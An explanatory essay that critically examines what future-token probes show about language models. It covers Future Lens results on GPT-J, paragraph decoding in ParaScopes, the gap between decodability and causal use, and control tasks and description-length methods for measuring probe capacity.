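# What it shows, and does not show, that a probe can read a language model's future tokens

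## What a future-token probe is and what is inferred from it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes each one from everything before it. A future-token probe is a separate, much simpler predictor that takes the numbers inside the network at one point in a text and guesses a token the network has not yet written. Because the guess is often right, some researchers conclude that the network plans its text. Others conclude only that much of the upcoming text can be predicted from those numbers. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing what the probe reads and where the later token comes from.

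### How a language model writes

Tokens are small pieces of text, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-J, the open six-billion-parameter model that *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied, has 50,400. Each token enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J), which then passes through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). The vector that the network holds for one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A six-token prompt therefore produces 6 × 28 = 168 hidden states in GPT-J.

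Nearly all current language models are transformers. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, a transformer layer changes a hidden state in two steps. First, attention reads the states at the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads to the current state. Then a small feed-forward network processes the current position alone and adds its own output. No information flows from later positions to earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input. It is also a common place to put a probe.

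After the final layer the network converts the state at the last position into one score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding method then picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is chosen about one time in five. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

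Pal and colleagues use the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which a model continues with "New York City". At the word "in", the final hidden state yields "New". The model appends "New", and the final hidden state at that word yields "York". "City" follows in the same way.

The network computes the state at "in" before it writes "York", and writing "York" later does not change that state. Anything the state carries about "York" therefore comes from the prompt and the trained weights. After the network writes "New", attention at later positions can still read the state at "in", so that state could affect the prediction of "York". The same attention can also read the states at "Madison", "Square" and "Garden" directly.

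What a probe can predict also depends on whether the model uses greedy decoding or sampling. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so there is one right answer for the probe to find. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) observes that, in general, tokens beyond the next one depend on the model's own outputs as well as on the prefix. Under sampling, those outputs can vary. If the first draw after "in" is "Manhattan", then "York" may never come, so a probe at "in" can at best estimate the probability that it will. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from greedy decoding for simplicity, and suggests extending the method to sampling by either averaging the label over several sampled continuations or training the probe to predict a distribution over labels.

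### How a researcher trains a probe

Throughout, k counts positions ahead of the hidden state that the probe reads. For the state at "in", k = 1 is the next token, "New", k = 2 is "York" and k = 3 is "City". A future token is one with k of 2 or more. The next token is excluded because the network turns the state at "in" into a prediction of "New", so we would expect a probe to find "New" there. *LightMTP* (2026), on training models to predict several tokens at once, uses the same numbering. Pal and colleagues number the next token N = 0, so k = N + 1 for every distance in their paper.

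To train a probe, the researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the network over many texts, and stores the hidden state from a chosen layer at each position of interest. The network then continues generating text, and the researcher records the token k positions after the stored state. Each state, labelled with its later token, is one training example. Here, the 4,096 numbers at "in" are labelled "York". The researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels from the states and scores it on texts not used in training.

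The simplest classifier in common use is the linear softmax probe. In the version that Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write down, it is

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per number in the state, and $b$ is a list of constants, one per token. The score for "York" is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, using the weights in the "York" row, plus a constant. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is $-\log f(h)_y$, with $y$ the token that really came later. The loss is near zero if the probe gave that token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

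Even a simple probe can have many parameters. With GPT-J's dimensions, $W$ holds 50,400 × 4,096 numbers, a little over 206 million, so the probe can learn a good deal by itself. Researchers use control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, to find out how much. In the running example, the state at "in" must carry the information the network needs to write "New". A probe could use that information and learn, from the training labels alone, that "York" often comes after "New". It would then get "York" right even if the state held nothing about "York" itself. So a probe's score means little without a baseline. Ma and Rui compare their probes on ordinary text with a predictor that uses only overall token frequencies, and Pal and colleagues compare theirs with a bigram model, which predicts a token from the one before it. From here on, a future token is called decodable when the probe beats a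 stated baseline of this kind.

Studies also differ in what the probe predicts. Ma and Rui use the model's own continuation as the label. The probes in *LightMTP* predict the tokens of existing web text, which may differ from what the model would have written. Dong and colleagues predict a feature of the whole answer, such as its length or which animal appears in a story, rather than a single token. Their probe has a hidden layer, so it isn't linear. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) try to predict an entire paragraph. One of their methods maps the hidden state to a vector that represents the coming paragraph, and a separate decoder turns that vector into prose.

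### Four claims about "York"

Suppose a probe on the state at "in" correctly predicts "York", and does so on new text and well above a sensible baseline. This result could be taken to support at least four different claims.

The weakest inference is that the information is *extractable*: a suitably trained probe can predict "York" from the state. This is a correlation between the network's states and its later output, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly classes probing as a correlational method. The correlation does not show whether any part of the network reads the information.

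A model *uses* the information if changing it changes what the model goes on to write. No probe can establish this, because a probe sits outside the network and works on copies of its states. Testing it requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run and compares the outputs. (Steering, the other common intervention, adds a chosen direction to the state instead.) For example, the researcher could take the state at "in" from a run on "The Superdome is located in", which calls for "New Orleans", and patch it into the run on the "Madison Square Garden" prompt. Both prompts lead to "New", so the swap should leave the next token unchanged, and any difference should appear one token later. If the patched network writes "New Orleans", the state at "in" carried something that the network used for k = 2.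 If it writes "New York", the network probably took the second word from somewhere else, most likely from "Madison Square Garden", which is still in the prompt, where attention can access it. A swap at one layer does not test the other layers.

A stronger claim is that the later word *shapes the earlier ones*. "New York City" is a poor example for this, because a network that had only learned the name as a string would start with "New" anyway. The shorter prompt "Madison Square Garden is located" is a better example, because "in" fits before "New York City" and "on" fits before "Manhattan Island". If a researcher strengthens the representation of "Manhattan Island" in the state at "located", and the network switches from "in" to "on", then a representation of a later word has changed an earlier word to fit it. Use alone doesn't require this, since a state could determine the later word without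 affecting the words in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes this extra requirement in its definition of planning, under which an internal feature must both encode the future token and influence the text leading up to it.

The last claim is that the model *intends* to write "York", or, more sensibly, to name the city. This adds something of a different kind, because intentions belong with goals, beliefs and desires. In a music box, the pins for the final bar are on the cylinder before the first note sounds. Anyone who can read the pins can predict that bar, and moving a pin changes it. The final bar is therefore extractable and the pins are used, yet nobody credits the box with an intention to play it. A language model is far more complicated than a music box, and perhaps some of the added complexity is of the right kind. *Before the Choice*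 (Sion, 2026) holds that the capacity to represent conditional future outcomes may contribute to intentional agency on some accounts but does not suffice for it. Interventions can show what a representation does, but whether that amounts to an intention depends on what one takes an intention to be.

If the first step fails, the later claims may still be true. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, and a network may store and use "York" in a form that no weighted sum picks out. Sion argues more generally that a failed detection supports conclusions only about the instrument and the cases tested, and Pochinkov and colleagues concede that there may be plans their decoders cannot detect.

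### One prompt behind both

The Superdome swap already suggests how "York" could be extractable and yet unused at "in". A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. The needle is a decent predictor, and pushing it down by hand will not make it rain. For the hidden state and the later word, the two possibilities look like this:

- Use: prompt → state at "in" → "York".
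- Common cause: prompt → state at "in", and separately prompt → "York", with no arrow from the state to the word.

A probe can score equally well in both cases. It takes an intervention on the state to separate them.

The common-cause case can arise from ordinary attention. At "in", attention gathers information from "Madison Square Garden", which helps the model predict "New". At "New", attention gathers information from the same three words again, and the model writes "York". A probe may be able to read "York" from the state at "in", even though the model produces it from what it gathers at "New". Ma and Rui raise this possibility for rhyming couplets. The state at the end of the first line may accumulate information about the rhyme because attention there reads the rhyming word, without any later computation using that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges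 with Scale*, give the clearer example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could likely predict many numbers ahead, though the task needs no planning.

The state at "in" nearly always affects "York" indirectly, because it produces "New", and "New", once written, makes "York" more likely. This route runs through the visible text and would exist even in a network that computed nothing beyond the next token. Choosing a second prompt whose answer also begins with "New" keeps this route constant, so any remaining effect must have travelled inside the network. Real networks may well use several routes at once, and the question is then how much each contributes to the effect.

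As Sion points out, the complete input to a deterministic model constrains all the activations that follow, so the probe does not discover information that the prompt lacked. The open question is how the network organises the prompt's information and whether it then uses it.

### What researchers have concluded

Dong and colleagues argue that if a model plans its whole response while processing the prompt, then features of that response should be predictable from the prompt's hidden states. That seems right. But they then conclude from non-trivial prediction that the model exhibits "response planning", which does not follow, because a common cause would produce the same prediction. The term is harmless if it is simply defined as such prediction, and they do say that whether the representations influence generation needs further investigation. The definition is also useful in practice, since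 anyone forecasting an answer's length to allocate computing power doesn't need to know what causes what. But "planning" means more than this to most readers, so few will read the paper's claim that models "plan at least part of their entire response in advance" as a claim only about a classifier's accuracy.

Hanna and Ameisen reject the inference from decoding future tokens to planning. They hold that claims of planning need causal evidence, and they reserve the term for a representation that causes both the later word and the words leading up to it. They also note that Pal and colleagues decoded future tokens without calling it planning.

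Other papers take intermediate positions, or discuss decisions instead of planning. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning by decodability, as Dong and colleagues do, but they say that they are setting the anthropomorphic question aside and that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that are not there. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats the fact that hidden states capture some of the variance in future tokens as a sign of planning behaviour. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) use a probe to predict whether a model will call an external tool, and they describe this decision as encoded early. They also use steering, which provides evidence that probing alone can't. That evidence concerns whether the model uses the encoded information, and calling it a "decision" still needs a separate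 argument. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, object to inferring a decision from a probe at all. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its hidden state must carry what it needs to produce that name, so a probe for the final answer may be detecting a word that is about to appear rather than a conclusion the model has reached.

Ma and Rui call the representation at a position "planning-compatible" if a probe decodes the later word there substantially better than at other positions. They reserve "causally active planning site" for positions where patching redirects the output. "Compatible" seems about right, because a state that predicts "York" is equally consistent with a network that relies on that state and one that attends to "Madison Square Garden" again.

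## Reading later tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J

Pal and colleagues wanted to know how often a single hidden state of GPT-J is enough to recover the tokens GPT-J will generate two, three or four positions later. They knew of no earlier work on decoding tokens well beyond the next one from a single hidden state. They tried two linear probes and two methods that use GPT-J itself to decode the state. The paper's headline figure, an accuracy of just over 48% at k = 2, comes from one of the methods that use GPT-J.

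### Four ways to read "York"

The simplest method is a linear softmax probe that maps the hidden state at "in" to a distribution over the vocabulary. Pal and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and every distance ahead.

The second method is also linear, but it predicts the hidden state GPT-J will have at "New" after its final layer. GPT-J's own output step then turns the predicted state into token scores, so the probe doesn't have to learn how hidden states map to tokens. This method extends the logit lens, a technique from the blogger nostalgebraist that applies the output step to intermediate states to see which next token scores highest.

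The third method involves no training. The researchers run GPT-J on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and at the last position they replace the hidden state at some layer with the state from "in" at the same layer. Nothing in the generic prompt suggests New York, so if GPT-J then writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried enough information to produce it.

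The fourth method learns a prompt, because a generic one may be a bad place to put the state. The learned prompt is a list of ten vectors, each of 4,096 numbers, that replace embedded words and need not correspond to any real ones. Training keeps GPT-J frozen and adjusts only these vectors, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the transplanted run and those of the original run. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Pal and colleagues trained one prompt per layer. Koyena Pal recalled in *Opening AI's Black Box*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with her and her adviser David Bau, that translating a learned prompt back into words produced gibberish.

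### What the four methods recovered

The texts came from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-J. Pal and colleagues sampled 100,000 token positions for training the linear maps, with an average of 518 tokens of context. They used 10,000 of these for the learned prompts, and tested every method on another 1,000 positions. A readout counts as correct if its top token matches GPT-J's own top token at that distance. These are the accuracies at each method's best layer, in per cent:

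| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The k = 1 column is a check that the methods work. At k = 2, the baseline is a bigram table built from 900,000 Pile documents, which scores 20.1%. Both linear maps beat it by seven to nine points, so on this test even a linear probe can decode "York" from the state at "in". The learned prompt more than doubles the baseline score. The fixed prompts show no clear improvement over the table, given a margin of error of around three points with 1,000 test positions.

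Pal and colleagues found that the learned prompt did about as well on multi-token names like "New York City" as elsewhere, or slightly worse (44%, 42% and 37% at k = 2, 3 and 4), so such names don't account for most of its accuracy. Accuracy varied much more with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The learned prompt recovered the k = 2 token 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, 77% when it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% when it was above 90%.

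The learned prompt works best on states from layer 14, halfway through the network, whereas accuracy at k = 1 peaks at the last layer. Bau suggested in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the late layers erase information about later tokens and use the space for something else. That may be right, but part of the decline after the middle layers comes from the method. The transplanted state can help with "York" only if attention at the next position reads it, which can happen only in layers above the transplant. A state inserted at layer 27 leaves one such layer, and a state inserted at layer 28 leaves none. The linear maps don't have this limitation, and the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described their curves as "flattish, climbing a little bit".

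The answer may come partly from the method rather than the state. A learned prompt has only 40,960 trainable parameters, compared with about 206 million in the vocabulary probe, so it can hardly have memorised many phrases. But all of GPT-J's layers above the transplant also take part in the decoding, and they can draw on everything they learned in training. Bau describes the state as holding a kind of pointer, which the model's weights expand into a phrase. If so, a state that held little more than "Madison Square Garden" and "a place comes next" could still yield "New York", because the weights can supply the city.

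### Easy positions and supplied tokens

To simplify the analysis, Pal and colleagues trained and tested only on positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This raises the scores, because a model tends to be right where it is confident, and the confidence figures show that later tokens are far easier to recover there. The learned prompt would probably score below 48.4% on unselected text, though the paper gives no figure for this.

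A more serious problem affects the two transplant methods. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, the project's web page, describe the decoding as "based only on the information within that single hidden state". This is true of the linear maps. For the transplants, the paper's equations give a different picture. With k in place of the paper's N, the prediction at distance k is

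$$\hat{y}_k = G\big([c_1, \dots, c_M, x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+k-1}] \;\|\; h^l_M := h^l_T\big)$$

Here $G$ is GPT-J, $c_1$ to $c_M$ are the tokens of the fixed or learned prompt, and the expression after the bars replaces the state at the prompt's last position with the state from position $T$ of the original text. The terms $x_{T+1}$ to $x_{T+k-1}$ are the tokens between that state and the target. Along with the transplanted state, GPT-J therefore receives "New" when it predicts "York" and "New York" when it predicts "City". Pal and colleagues describe training the prompt with the previous generation "given correctly", and Pal confirmed in the interview that they had supplied the correct earlier tokens at k = 3 and k = 4.

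This explains why the fixed prompts in the table get better with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%, while the linear maps get worse, as one would expect. The improvement can't come from the transplanted state containing more about the fourth token than about the second. But at k = 4, GPT-J has three correct tokens in a row to continue from, which help it predict the next one.

The paper doesn't establish how much of the learned prompt's 46.9% at k = 4 comes from the state, because it doesn't report a run with the same prompt and supplied tokens but no transplant. It also has no n-gram baseline beyond k = 2 because, as Pal explained, the tables for three and four tokens were too large to compute. The fixed prompts can serve as a crude substitute, since their transplants seem to have achieved little at k = 2. The learned prompt's lead over them shrinks from 27.6 points at k = 2 to 13.7 at k = 3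 and 10.4 at k = 4. This looks much more like the decline in the linear maps than the learned prompt's flat scores of 48.4%, 43.7% and 46.9% do. At k = 2 the model is given only one token, and a bigram table given the same token gets 20.1%, so most of the learned prompt's advantage there probably does come from the state. The k = 3 and k = 4 figures are much weaker evidence about what a single state contains.

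### Reading a state and testing its use

Pal and colleagues call both transplant methods causal interventions. In a sense they are, because replacing the state changes what GPT-J writes. But they change only the run on the generic prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-J did with the state at "in" when it processed the original sentence.

In the Superdome swap, "Madison Square Garden" stays in the prompt, so a changed output would mean that GPT-J relied on the state at "in" even though it had another source. The transplant deliberately removes that other source, so GPT-J has to take its information from the transplanted state. If it then produces "York", the state was sufficient for that prediction, but GPT-J may not have used it to predict "York" in the original run.

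A failed transplant is also inconclusive about the original run. The fixed prompts predicted the token no better than a bigram table, even though the learned prompts recovered it from the same states almost half the time.

The transplants show that GPT-J's own upper layers can turn the state into "York", which an ordinary probe can't show. But the layers do this well only after a learned prompt, which no real text would produce. Patching is still needed to find out whether GPT-J uses the state this way when it processes real text.

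The project's web page goes much further than this in presenting the Future Lens, a tool that uses a learned prompt to decode four tokens from every hidden state of a text. For "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" yield places such as Australia and Boston, and layer 25 yields "Back to the Future". Pal and colleagues write that the transformer "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". The decoded tokens show that the title can be extracted with GPT-J's help, but they are no evidence that the model intends to say it.

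### From four tokens to a paragraph

Pal and colleagues stopped at k = 4 and worked only with GPT-J, mostly on English text. Exact tokens do not seem to stay readable much further ahead. Ma and Rui found that on general text their linear probes did no better than a word-frequency baseline by k = 8. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed up to eight tokens ahead in chain-of-thought text, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The right token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined overall. The probe stayed accurate further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

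A hidden state might still carry the gist of later text without the exact words. Pochinkov and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They had the model write up to a million texts from prompts that gave a title and a vague list of topics, then split the texts at double line breaks into about ten million paragraphs. They took the hidden states at the line-break token just before each paragraph and tried to recover the paragraph from them in two ways.

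One method copies the states from every layer into a run that contains only a start marker and a double line break, then lets the model write up to 128 tokens. It resembles Future Lens's fixed prompt, except that the model isn't given the correct tokens as it writes. The other uses a linear map from the outputs of the last 12 layers to a paragraph vector of 1,024 numbers. The paragraph vectors come from SONAR, a text encoder and decoder.

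To score the results, Pochinkov and colleagues use a separate model to represent each text as a vector and measure the cosine similarity to the real paragraph, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Source of the text | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Llama, given the whole preceding text | 0.82 |
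| The real paragraph, encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

A second scoring model gives both methods lower scores but ranks them in the same order. These scores are the basis for the paper's claim that the states hold information equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. The claim means that the recovered paragraph resembles the real one about as closely as a paragraph written from the real one's first five tokens does. Those five tokens themselves may not be recoverable.

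The SONAR map mainly recovers the topic. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, placed 76% of its paragraphs in at least a related domain, compared with 43% for the transplant, 51% for a prompt with ten real tokens and 4% for a blank one. But only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for the transplant and 17% for five real tokens. In one example, the original paragraph describes a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The SONAR version describes a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the transplant version is a template with gaps for the year, location and field.

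The five-token comparison favors the states in one respect, because the prompt contains only five real tokens, whereas the state at the line break comes after the title, the list of topics and every earlier paragraph. A state that encoded only the document's subject would score well on topic without encoding anything specific to the next paragraph.

Another of their experiments partly addresses this worry. Pochinkov and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 9B to generate pairs of paragraphs on different topics, then transplanted states from the tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for states before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the state at the break reflects the coming paragraph specifically. But almost nothing about that paragraph is readable even a few tokens earlier, and Pochinkov and colleagues call the model "relatively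 myopic". At the break, choosing the paragraph's first word requires the new topic anyway.

They also trained a linear map to predict an outline of the entire text from the states at the end of the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but shared even minimal detail only 24% of the time. For a text about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the decoded outline begins with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs". Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that either the model does not plan at this scale or a linear map can't read the plan, and they lean towards the first. For the paragraph results, they leave open how far the decoded signals cause what the model writes.

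## Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

A linear probe for Qwen3-32B, a larger open model than GPT-J, has 151,936 × 5,120 weights, or about 778 million, compared with 206 million for GPT-J. Ma and Rui train theirs for rhyming couplets on 1,000 examples. Success on new text shows that such a probe has not just memorized whole training examples. But it may still have learned which words tend to go with which labels, because the same words recur in the test. Control tasks measure how well a probe can do by learning such associations alone.

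### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked mainly with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. They took the hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer's attention. The correct tags came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English with 45 tags.

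The control task gives each word type in the vocabulary one tag, drawn at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. (A word type is a word counted once, however often it occurs.) If the draw gives "garden" the adverb tag, then "garden" is labeled an adverb in every training and test sentence, whatever the context. If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for type $v$, a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ has the labels $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$.

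Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word "garden" from the hidden state and memorise its tag. Even a probe that memorised every tag in the training data would score below 100%, because some test words never appear in training and it could only guess their tags.

Each word must keep the same random tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence had its own random tag, there would be no word-to-tag mapping to learn, and any probe would score at chance on new text. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses labels randomized for each occurrence and treats the result as a chance baseline, not as a measure of probe capacity.

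Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results on ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
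| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

On real tags, the linear probe scores 97.2% and the probe with one large hidden layer scores 97.3%. On the control task they score 71.2% and 92.8%, which are 26.0 and 4.5 points lower. The probe with the large hidden layer learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dong and colleagues' probes for features of a whole answer also have a hidden layer, so their scores could partly reflect the probes' own capacity to learn the task.

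Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the probe did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang did find one kind of error consistent with memorisation. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the larger probe was combining separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a category that the hidden state didn't indicate.

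The lower half of the table shows that most of the probes' capacity was unnecessary. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. The usual way to limit a probe is dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs and units during training, but at a moderate setting it slightly lowered the selectivity of both large probes.

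### What the control score depends on

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden state as well as on the probe's capacity. The reasoning behind control tasks is that a hidden state can't contain a random label, so the probe must supply it. But the probe still needs the state to identify the word, and some states make this easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe, with its capacity unchanged, predicts random tags with 71.2% accuracy from ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from a version of ELMo with untrained contextual layers.

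Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on the first layer are more accurate on real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer are more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang favour one possible explanation, that probes on the first layer get extra help from recognising the word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same difficulty with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although another test in the paper had ranked it as highly selective. The paper questions whether the control score measures the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that fixed random tags look nothing like language, because each word keeps a single tag, as if "love" were always a noun or always a verb.

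### Counting the effort

A probe that memorises may reach the same accuracy as one that finds a simple rule, but it usually needs more examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p = 1/2$ and 10 bits at $p = 1/1024$. A good probe therefore makes the message short. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must also account for training one.

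In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, she sends the third block, and so on to the end. The total length is

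$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $y$ are the labels, $h$ the hidden states, and $\theta_i$ the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent. If the labels follow a rule that a few examples reveal, nearly every block is cheap. Arbitrary labels stay expensive for longer, because knowing the tag for "garden" doesn't help with "square".

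Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every context, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, a selectivity of −2.6. Accuracy can be higher on the random tags because a word's random tag never changes, whereas a vector that ignores context can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The code length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

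A second version of the method penalizes the complexity of the probe's weights directly and removes units the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 units in the first layer and 49 in the second for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Researchers therefore don't have to search by hand for a suitable probe size, as Hewitt and Liang did.

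### A control task for "York"

Hewitt and Liang's recipe can be applied to future tokens with a few changes. The following illustration is not a published experiment. It uses Pal and colleagues' linear probe from GPT-J's hidden states to its vocabulary, at k = 2.

1. Store the hidden states from one layer, each with the token that GPT-J writes two positions later. The state at "in" has the label "York".
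2. Count how often each token occurs among these labels.
3. For each token type in the vocabulary, draw one label at random according to those counts. "in" might get "river", and "Garden" might get a comma. Make the draw once and keep it for training and test texts alike.
4. Train a second probe of the same form, on the same states and with the same settings, to predict the drawn labels. The right answer at "in" is now "river" in every text.
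5. Score both probes on held-out positions and subtract.

Drawing the random labels from the real counts makes the two tasks equally easy to guess on average. A single draw can still be lopsided, because a few very common tokens make up a large share of any text, and the draw for "the" sets the label at every "the". Averaging over repeated draws would reduce the imbalance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses three random seeds for each real and control task. When the probed property concerns a pair or triple of tokens, it also assigns the random label to the whole pair or triple, which makes memorising harder. Here, "located in" and "lives in" would each get their own label.

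The real probe scored 27.5%. If the control probe scored 10%, selectivity would be 27.5 − 10 = 17.5 points, and a lookup from the current token to a label could explain only a small part of the real score. A low control score would therefore address the concern that a probe with 206 million weights could score well by learning such a lookup.

A high control score is quite possible and would be harder to interpret. The drawn label depends only on the current token, which may well be easy to identify from the hidden state, whereas the real label depends on everything GPT-J goes on to do. The control probe could score 60%, for a selectivity of −32.5, even if the states held plenty of information about "York". Part-of-speech tagging mostly avoids this problem because probes reach 97% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang encountered it in a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence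 grammatically depends on. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on that task and 93.0% on its control.

For future tokens, shrinking the probe and tracking both scores would probably be more useful. For example, compressing each of GPT-J's states to 100 numbers would cut the probe from 206 million weights to about 5.4 million. If the control score then fell sharply while the real score stayed high, as happened with the small probes on ELMo, memorising could not be the main source of the real score. The code lengths offer another comparison that doesn't require the two tasks to have similar ceilings.

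### A regularity that random labels destroy

Besides memorising labels for the current token, a probe can learn in training which tokens tend to follow others. It can then read "New" from the state at "in" and supply "York" itself. This also works on unseen text, because "York" often follows "New", but it is not evidence that the network had computed "York".

The control task cannot detect this. Its labels depend on the token "in", so the control probe gains nothing from reading the signal for "New". When the researcher subtracts the control score, the selectivity still includes everything the real probe gained from the connection between "New" and "York". That gain could be large, since the linear probe beat Pal and colleagues' bigram table by only about seven points. Measuring description length does not solve the problem, because a frequent word pair is a simple rule that a probe learns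 from few examples and that produces a short code.

The control could assign the random label according to the next token instead of the current one. For example, if "New" were assigned "river", the right answer would be "river" wherever GPT-J is about to write "New". To succeed, a probe would have to read the next token from the state and look up its label, which is the suspected shortcut. A high score would show that the probe can do this, but not how much of its score on the real task came from doing it.

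Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, redesign the control around a suspected shortcut. They take hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and patch each one into a run where the model must answer immediately. A probe then predicts from the state whether the patched run will give the correct answer. This target has a weakness comparable to that of a future token. Runs patched with states from early in the reasoning give correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs.

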